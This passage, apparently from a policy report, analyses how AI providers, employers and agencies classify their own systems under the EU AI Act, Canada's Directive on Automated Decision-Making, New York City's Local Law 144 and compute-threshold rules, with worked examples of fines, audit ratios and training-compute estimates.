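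A provider that made an honest mistake therefore has to comply belatedly but is not fined for the misclassification. The provider's own file is likely to be the main evidence of its intent, so a well-argued file can also protect a provider that chose its classification first and then commissioned arguments for it.

Article 99 sets the fines. The Act has no separate fine for misclassification, so the one most likely to apply is the fine for breaching a high-risk provider's duties, which is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% of turnover that Gowling WLG mentions applies to banned practices. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage. The Omnibus extended this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category.

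These limits strongly affect the incentive to lie. The table applies the break-even formula from the previous section, $B/(B+F)$, to that section's hypothetical saving of €400,000 and the Act's maximum fines.

| Provider | Highest possible fine | Break-even detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with €2 million turnover | €60,000 | 87% |
| Small mid-cap with €100 million turnover, before the Omnibus | €15 million | 2.6% |
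| The same company after the Omnibus | €3 million | 11.8% |
| Large company with €10 billion turnover | €300 million | 0.13% |

A start-up that cares only about money would gain from a false claim unless it was almost certain to be caught. Real fines may fall below the maximum, and the authority must also prove intent to circumvent, so the true break-even probabilities of being caught are higher. A start-up's compliance costs may be well below €400,000, which would lower its break-even probability, as would the risk of losing customers. The fine on its own deters large providers far more than small ones.

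A company faces a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover if it gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request. A false entry in the register is not a reply to a request, so this fine may not apply to it, though the member state could have its own penalty.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, wider powers over some systems. These include most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the European Union allows fines for any breach of the Act, including a breach of the registration duty. The AI Office can also enter business premises, copy records and order a company to retain data. Such an order would stop the maker of a CV program from deleting its applicant scores, but only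 from the day the order arrived. The AI Office must publish its decisions with the companies' names, which adds to the reputational damage.

### How many systems have no clear tier

A provider can choose a favourable reading only where the rules leave doubt. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, estimated how common such doubt was by applying drafts of the AI Act to more than 100 AI systems used in companies (*AI Act*, 2023). It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%, so the share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included some in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

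The 40% figure probably overstates the doubt that a provider would face. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's public *Risk Classification Database* attributes the unclear results partly to missing information about some systems, and a provider knows its own system better. The sample also came mainly from industry and leaned towards Germany and the rest of the EU. The analysis did not consider the exemptions in Article 6(3), which settle some cases but raise new questions about what counts as "preparatory" or "narrow".

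The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* later examined 628 German AI start-ups under the adopted Act. The researchers assessed each company's highest-risk use, combining legal expertise with classification by a language model and checking results by hand. They could not reach a conclusion for 69 start-ups, or 11%. Of the remaining 559, they classified 142 as high-risk (25.4%), 147 as subject only to transparency duties (26.3%) and 270 as low-risk (48.3%). The high-risk share of the whole sample would be about 23% if none of the undecided companies were high-risk and about 34% if all of them were.

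The two studies differ in their samples and methods, so the fall from 40% to 11% does not prove that the final law is clearer. Both also report researchers' conclusions rather than providers' declarations, so they show how often a provider might have a choice of tier, but not how many providers chose the wrong one.

### Loophole or deliberate choice

In September 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the Act, European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other civil-society organisations called the exemption a dangerous loophole. They objected that companies with an interest in avoiding the high-risk tier would decide whether they belonged in it, and that authorities would struggle to enforce the rules. The four conditions and the bar on profiling in the final text, which negotiators agreed on later, give providers less freedom than the versions the organisations criticised.

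In Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, the lawyer Wesley Horion takes the opposing view that self-assessment is a deliberate choice, not a loophole. He says it reduces administrative burdens and avoids requiring every provider to use an outside assessor just to learn its tier. He adds that it raises the stakes for providers, who must exercise sound legal judgement and document it.

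Horion is right that the legislators chose this arrangement knowingly, and the cost argument is reasonable if only about a quarter of providers are high-risk. But providers can still abuse an arrangement that was chosen deliberately. The accountability he describes depends on an authority that asks for files and has the staff to understand them. The critics' case is strongest for providers that keep no file because they claim to be outside Annex III, and for small companies with little to lose from a fine. Requiring providers to record why a system is outside Annex III, at least for software sold to employers, banks or schools, would address the missing files at a much lower cost than compulsory outside assessment.

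### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal agencies classify themselves with a points system. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2025, an agency that wants to automate all or part of an administrative decision must first complete an online form, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Some questions measure risk, such as whether a decision's effects are reversible. Others concern mitigation, such as consultation with experts and procedures for testing data.

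The risk answers produce a raw impact score, $R$, as a percentage of the maximum. The mitigation answers produce a separate score, $M$. The final score, $S$, is

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.85R & \text{if } M \text{ is at least 80\% of its maximum} \\ R & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A score of up to 25% puts the system in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III and anything higher in Level IV.

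Suppose an agency wants to automate decisions on a housing benefit, and its risk answers give a raw score of 55%, which is Level III. Its mitigation answers earn 78% of the available points, so it gets no deduction. The agency then answers "yes" to one more question, about a documented process for testing its data, and reaches 80%. The deduction now applies and lowers the final score to 46.75%, which is Level II. The system may then decide claims without direct human involvement, whereas at Level III a human must make the final decision on each claim.

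If the new testing process is real and useful, the agency deserves some credit. But testing does not make a wrongly refused claim less serious for the family, and the lower level removes the official who might have noticed the mistake. Under the Commission's draft, by contrast, adding a human reviewer does not by itself lower the tier. The 80% threshold also means that a single answer can make a large difference to an agency at 78% or 79%, but none to one at 60%.

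Canada makes more of the classification public than the EU does. Agencies must publish the results of their assessments on the government's open-data portal, so a claimant's lawyer can compare the answers with what the agency does. An EU provider keeps its reasoning in its own files. Publication makes wrong answers easier to find but does not measure how many there are.

The Directive also requires peer review from Level II upwards. At Levels II and III, the agency must consult at least one qualified expert, who may work elsewhere in government, and publish the review or a summary of it before the system goes live. Level IV requires at least two experts. Level I requires no review, so an agency's mitigation answers can also remove the requirement. For example, a system with a raw score of 29% would need peer review, but the deduction lowers its score to 24.65%, which puts it in Level I.

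## New York's hiring-tool law: employers decide whether they need an audit

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that sells a hiring tool decides whether the tool is high-risk, but in New York City each employer that uses such a tool decides whether it needs an audit. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

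### Which tools need an audit

The law covers software that derives from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. The employer must also use that output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this last phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
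- The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion it reached on other grounds, such as a recruiter's judgement.

Soon after DCWP adopted the rule in April 2023, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) noted that employers could apparently use a tool in any other way without an audit. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties.

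Suppose the CV-screening program's score counts for 40% of an employer's decision to interview someone, and a recruiter's ratings of the CV and the cover letter count for 30% each. The score has more weight than any other criterion, so the employer needs an audit. If the employer rewrites its policy to combine the two ratings into one "recruiter's assessment" worth 60%, the score no longer has the most weight, and the employer can argue that it needs no audit. The program still produces the same scores, and the same people get interviews.

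The weight a written policy gives the program's score may also differ from the weight recruiters give it in practice. If recruiters open only the top twenty CVs, the applicant in twenty-first place has been rejected on the program's ranking alone. An outsider would need the recruiters' records to notice this.

The rule doesn't cover a program that only converts a CV from one file format to another, because that produces no "simplified output". It also doesn't cover a program if people chose all its inputs and weights, because the rule requires a computer to have set at least some of them. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, the law also doesn't apply when an employer uses a tool to search a database of CVs or to choose whom to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

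An employer that concludes the law does not apply to it does not have to tell anyone. In the EU, by contrast, a provider that claims an exemption must at least write down its reasons and register.

### What the auditor measures

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

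The main calculation is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate.

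US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discriminatory effect, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The employer must post a summary of the audit results on the employment section of its website. At least ten business days before it uses the tool on applicants who live in the city, it must notify them and say which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but DCWP does not require the employer to provide one.

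The law sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's penalty schedule, as American Legal Publishing reproduces it, lists $375 for the first violation and $1,350 for the second.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how much of this an ordinary job seeker could see. About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices for 13 (about 3%).

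These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance." The term describes what the public knows, since the employer itself either complies or does not.

Wright and colleagues give seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice. The employer may use no such tool, or may have sent its notices by email or post, and both are lawful. It may never have heard of the law, may be using a tool while it looks for an auditor, or may have decided to keep a completed audit private, all of which are violations. It may have posted the documents somewhere the students didn't look. Or it may use a tool and have decided that the law does not cover it. That decision could be correct, mistaken or dishonest.

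The rule itself gives the employer discretion. In the example with the 40% score, the employer can determine whether an audit happens by changing how it describes its own process, and the city has no routine way to notice. But the count of 18 reports is not evidence of intent, because it would be the same if most of the other 373 employers used no covered tool or if most had hired lawyers to help them avoid the audit requirement. To prove evasion, an investigator would need internal evidence, such as a policy that the employer rewrote on legal advice while its recruiters worked as before.

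Interviews give some idea of which explanation is common. Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. This conclusion is based on the views of people who work in the field rather than a count of employers, and a company can sincerely consider its tool exempt. DCWP says its December 2022 revision gave the definition "greater focus", which fits the claim that it was narrowed, but the final version of April 2023 widened its description of machine learning.

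### How the choice of data changes the result

Employers that accept they need an audit can still influence its result. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues studied this in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They collected every published audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city has no central collection.

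Auditors must normally use historical data, which are records of real applicants. DCWP lets an employer limit these records to one region or period if the published summary explains why. An employer can also pool its records with those of other employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs.

The invented figures below show the effect of pooling.

| Records in the audit | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
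|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's own | 100 of 200 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Other employers' | 900 of 1,800 (50%) | 870 of 1,800 (48.3%) | 0.97 |
| All of them together | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 940 of 2,000 (47%) | 0.94 |

The employer may publish only the 0.94 if it gave its own records to the auditor. Pooling helps small employers with too few applicants for a meaningful calculation, but the rule also allows it for an employer with three years of statistically significant data of its own. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of a published audit came from the employer that posted it. Some employers' reports contained identical results, apparently from the same underlying analysis.

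If there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used historical data, and Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type in the rest. Some auditors had used a random-number function to score fictitious applicants. Random scores will differ little between large groups, however biased the real tool is.

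The median can also hide a difference that matters to applicants. Suppose the CV program scores 200 men and 200 women, and 100 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If recruiters open only the top twenty CVs and reject the rest unread, and 16 of those twenty come from men and 4 from women, women's CVs are opened at a quarter of the rate of men's, a ratio of 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the required measures for this kind of mismatch with how employers use the tools.

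### Applicants missing from the calculation

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits they far outnumbered those with complete records. The auditor must report the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could matter. Suppose that the tool selected $a_{sel}$ of the $a_{app}$ applicants known to belong to a group, and that another $x$ applicants have no recorded group. The group's true selection rate, $SR_a$, then lies between two extremes:

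$$\frac{a_{sel}}{a_{app}+x} \leq SR_a \leq \frac{a_{sel}+x}{a_{app}+x}.$$

On both sides, all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The tool rejected them on the left and selected them on the right.

The sample audit in DCWP's rule shows how much people with missing demographic data could change a result. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. According to a note, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If the white selection rate stays the same, the ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. The extremes are implausible because all 250 people would have to be Black, and the tool would have to have rejected or selected all of them. But the ratio falls below 0.8 if only 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected.

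In the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones. Both figures count ratios that could have been below 0.8, and the true ratios may well be higher.

DCWP prohibits employers from filling the gaps by inferring an applicant's race or sex, which avoids one source of error. But an employer can still choose not to ask applicants for these details, and may then have too few usable records and so qualify to use test data.

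### Why an employer might not publish

An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives federal regulators and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case. No federal agency has promised to spare employers that publish such figures under a local law. Wright and colleagues estimate the maximum fine for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year and argue that a lawsuit could cost much more. Avoided lawsuits are part of the saving $B$ in the earlier incentive condition, so an employer can gain by skipping even a cheap audit.

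The employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason not to publish them, and the published results may be better than those of hiring tools in general. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios exceeded 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employer discretion may explain this, though fair tools or favourable data could produce the same pattern.

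Some employers do publish unflattering figures. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. This is compatible with the 96%, because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each and one low ratio puts an audit in the 53%.

Null compliance also affects employers that have published before. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023, but only 13 had a counterpart for 2024. The other employers may have stopped using the tool, decided that it was exempt, or failed to renew the audit. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting the reports centrally, which would make missing renewals easy to spot but would not show why they were missing. To find out, the city would have to require employers to state whether they use a hiring tool and, if they consider it exempt, why.

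### State auditors check the city's work

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's audit found enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

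*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, was written for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. It reports that the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. One company could account for several of them, so they may involve fewer than 17 of the 32 companies. It also reports that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

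All 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. DCWP was therefore checking companies that had already accepted that the law applied to them. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an authority should check most closely those who report nothing. The comparison suggests that DCWP often missed visible problems, but it provides no evidence about employers that had published no audit.

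DCWP relied mainly on complaints to reach those employers. Of the test calls that state auditors made to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP also asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since most test complaints were misrouted. According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review published audits more closely, and conduct interviews and demonstrations of tools. But it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without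 them, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had found.

It is disputed whether the law lets DCWP search for violations on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it does not, but the state auditors believed that DCWP could do this and rarely did.

DCWP sent its reply before Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, became its commissioner in early 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Neither enforcement nor a study changes the definition that gives employers their discretion. That definition is part of the rule that DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page lists as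 adopted, effective 5 July 2023.

*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, describes DCWP as having more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. With such an inventory, DCWP could see which tools an employer had judged exempt and ask the employer's recruiters how they use those tools.

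## Training compute: how it is counted, reported and checked

Employers in New York City can dispute how much weight a hiring tool's score carries. Laws on the most powerful AI models leave less room for dispute because they start from a number, the model's training compute. But the developer calculates that number itself, and the counting rules allow it several choices.

### The legal thresholds

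The lower of the EU's two compute thresholds helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. An earlier working paper proposed $10^{22}$, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The threshold is only indicative. For example, a model that took $10^{24}$ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

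The AI Act's upper threshold is $10^{25}$ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must then run adversarial tests, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois uses the same two thresholds and also requires outside audits. New York State's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses them too. A company could misstate its training compute more easily than its revenue, because financial auditors already check revenue but nobody routinely checks training compute.

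### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute crossing $10^{25}$ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Providers reserve computing capacity before they start training, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total, because its later work on the model counts towards it, even if the provider gives the improved version a new name.

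The notification states the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider reached it. A provider that estimates its model is below the threshold sends no notification, so a company's silence is ambiguous, as it is in New York City.

Most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers their computing resources and hand it over on request. According to the European Commission, open-source providers can be exempt from this duty unless their model poses systemic risk. An open-source developer that estimates its model's training compute at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP may therefore not have to keep the documentation that could prove it wrong, although the Commission still expects it to record how it made the estimate. Outsiders can count the parameters of an open-source model, which is one of the two numbers they need to estimate its training compute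 themselves.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk in its notification, usually by arguing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The European Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because in its view the underlying risk remains. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the provider's argument. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the original information proves misleading.

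The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time, so each year it should become easier to argue that a model trained with $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP falls below it. A company near the threshold can therefore report its compute honestly and make that argument instead of understating the figure.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order corrective measures or a recall. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as a systemic risk and fine the provider. It can also designate a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, so a low compute figure does not guarantee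 the lighter duties.

Suppose avoiding the extra duties saves a company €10 million and a company caught lying must still comply. The earlier formula, $B/(B+F)$, gives a break-even detection probability of 40% if the maximum fine is €15 million, and 3.2% for a company with €10 billion in turnover. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that California's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for violations. For a $10 million saving and one maximum penalty, the break-even probability is 91%.

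The AI Office began using its powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq does not list training compute among the subjects.

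An insider may be the person most likely to expose a false compute figure, because an engineer who scheduled the training run would know whether the reported chip-hours were correct. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an AI Office reporting tool that engineers, contractors and compliance staff can use anonymously.

### Two ways to estimate compute

The annex to the Commission's guidelines describes two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

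$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U.$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is the number of seconds they ran, $H$ is each chip's theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second, and $U$ is the average share of that speed the chips achieved.

The other method starts from the model's design. For many large language models, the annex gives the approximation

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D,$$

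where $P$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of training tokens, the word fragments it learns from. The factor of 6 comes from the two steps of training. To make a prediction, the model needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

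Suppose a company trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 5.4 trillion tokens. The second method gives

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \times (5.4 \times 10^{12}) = 9.72 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

which is 2.8% below the systemic-risk threshold.

Now suppose that an earlier checkpoint of the same model generated 1 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the company kept the best 100 billion as part of the 5.4 trillion. Generating text requires only the prediction step, so it took about $2 \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{12}$, or $0.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The annex gives no formula for this step, but under it providers should count this compute if the synthetic text is not public. They should also count the compute for the text they discarded, because they had to generate all of it to find the best part. The total is $1.032 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the company must notify the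 Commission. If it wrongly counted only the text it kept, it would get $9.78 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and would not notify the Commission.

The hardware method can be just as sensitive. The main training run might use 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 69.4 days. At a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the result is again $9.72 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At 42% utilisation it would be $1.02 \times 10^{25}$, and at 50%, the figure the Commission assumes in its examples, $1.21 \times 10^{25}$. The company measures its own utilisation, so an outsider who knows exactly how many chips it used and for how long still can't tell whether it crossed the threshold.

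The annex does remove one possible choice, because all operations count equally whatever their numerical precision. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a company that trained in 8-bit arithmetic cannot calculate its total from the slower 16-bit speed.

### What providers must count

A provider should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex lists exceptions, some of which let providers lawfully reduce the total.

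| Counts towards the $10^{25}$ threshold | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Initial training and later fine-tuning | Tests that only measure the model, including red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training behind any existing model weights that the provider merges or reuses | Training a "parent" model whose knowledge the provider distils into the new one |
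| Any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The exception for public data could change the result in the example, because the wording of the annex would let the company leave out the $0.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and return to $9.72 \times 10^{24}$ if it published its synthetic text. The European Commission made this exception because providers may be unable to distinguish public synthetic text from other public text. That reason does not apply to a company that generated the text itself, but the exception does not exclude such companies.

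The exceptions also make hardware checks harder, because a data centre's records include evaluations, abandoned experiments and repeated calculations alongside the training that counts towards the reported figure. A company could therefore lower that figure by describing some of its training as experimentation, and an auditor would need the records of individual jobs to notice.

### The 30% error margin

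A provider may use any method that is, in its "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If $R$ is the reported figure and $T$ the true one, the margin allows

$$0.7R \leq T \leq 1.3R.$$

A reported value just below $10^{25}$ FLOP is therefore compatible with a true value of up to about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$. If the Commission had defined the margin as 30% of the true value rather than of the reported value, the upper limit would be about $1.43 \times 10^{25}$.

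For the model with a true total of $1.032 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, any estimate from about $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ upwards would be within the margin. An honest provider's pre-training estimate could therefore fall below the threshold and still be within the guidelines.

The margin does not allow a provider to calculate $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and then subtract enough to fall below the threshold. The Commission allows the margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, particularly before training ends. The threshold in the Act has no such margin, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. A provider must also track its actual compute use during training, so a poor estimate becomes harder to excuse as its records accumulate. The Commission expects the provider to document its assumptions and uncertainties, and a higher, better-supported estimate in that documentation would be strong evidence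 against the provider.

Without such a file, an investigator would struggle to prove that a provider chose its assumptions to get a low figure. A utilisation estimate of 38% instead of 42% looks like ordinary engineering judgement. For true values between $10^{25}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the provider has considerable control over whether it reports.

### Lawful ways to stay below a threshold

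A company can report a false compute figure by hiding chips, inventing a low utilisation rate or leaving out private synthetic data. It can also count honestly, stay below the threshold and still build a model as capable as one above it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to do this. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines, and much of its legal analysis concerns a US executive order that the government revoked in January 2025. Its estimates of the computing savings are still useful, and the table compares them with the EU's current counting rules.

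| Technique | Estimated effect | How the EU counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and similar reuse of older models | Up to about 10 times less training compute | The new model's training counts, but the parent's does not |
| Fine-tuning | An extra 15% of training compute can improve general capabilities | The original provider must include it |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less training compute | The training behind the reused weights counts |
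| Heavier inference | 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can replace about 100 times more training | Computation after release does not count |

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". It is probably the most important of the four in the EU, because a provider doesn't have to count the teacher's training compute, even if it trained the teacher itself. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains a teacher above the threshold, never sells it, and then sells a student below the threshold. The provider must still include in the student's total the compute used to generate private training text with the teacher, but this may be far less than training the teacher took.

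The rules might still cover a teacher model that the company doesn't sell. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it offers others. A regulator could argue that training the student model is such a process. The company could answer that the Act excludes models used only for research and development before sale, and the guidelines don't resolve the question.

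The tenfold saving is near the optimistic end of the evidence. Pistillo and Villalobos base it partly on how much smaller student models are than their teachers, but size is not the same as training compute. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Even that would cut a model's training compute from $2 \times 10^{25}$ to $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

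The original provider has less scope to leave out fine-tuning compute, because the EU counts it toward the total. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training took. For a model trained with $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, it could use almost $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP without taking on a provider's duties. If it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, its limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, so a company modifying a model above $10^{25}$ FLOP would gain nothing by claiming not to know the figure.

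Pistillo and Villalobos place the point at which fine-tuning starts to matter much lower, at about 15%. They use a published scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its training compute. To reduce the error by 2%, which they consider the smallest reliably detectable improvement, a developer must multiply its compute by

$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144,$$

an increase of 14.4%. The Commission chose a third because it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, and because it does not want to burden every company that adapts one. The two figures answer different questions, but modifications between 15% and 33% could improve a model without giving anyone new duties as a provider.

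In model expansion, a provider trains a small model, adds untrained parameters, and continues training. The EU counts both stages, so the provider can't leave out the first. But the technique may require less total computation than training the large model from scratch. In that case, the provider reports a correct figure for a model that is more capable than one would expect from that amount of computation.

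Heavier inference means using more computation on each answer, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best. This costs money every time a customer uses the model, which limits its appeal as a way to avoid the law. The benefits of heavier inference also level off sooner for general tasks than for mathematics and coding.

Unlike removing the scores from the CV program, these techniques may lower the measured figure without making the product any less dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the threshold tenfold for models built by reusing others, or covering every student model whose teacher model is above the threshold. Both proposals would catch more capable models, but a regulator would have to rely on the company to report which techniques it used and which teacher model it started from.

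### Training across many small sites

A regulator might try to find unreported training runs by requiring companies to register large groups of AI chips. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated a developer that avoids such a register by spreading its chips over many small sites. This makes a false or missing report harder to detect, but it is not a lawful way to avoid a model threshold, because computation counts the same wherever it takes place.

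The simulation assumes that every site stays below the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, a registration limit from a proposed international agreement. The sites communicate over ordinary internet connections and have up to about two years to train the model. The authorities look for the sites through power use, satellite images, internet traffic and inspections.

Rahman estimates that the necessary hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, $31 million for $10^{25}$ and $3.8 billion for $10^{26}$. At the EU threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, training across several locations would cost about three times as much as training in a single location.

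Evading the EU threshold is less attractive than the $31 million cost makes it look, because small sites hold less memory, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more data than is efficient. After adjusting for this, Rahman finds that the $31 million run produces a model about as good as one that an ordinary data centre could train with $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is below the threshold, so the developer would have broken the rule to get a model that it could have trained lawfully. The first configuration in the results to exceed $10^{25}$ on the adjusted measure costs $441 million. Rahman considers that measure too pessimistic for models trained on only moderately more data than is efficient, so the true disadvantage may be smaller.

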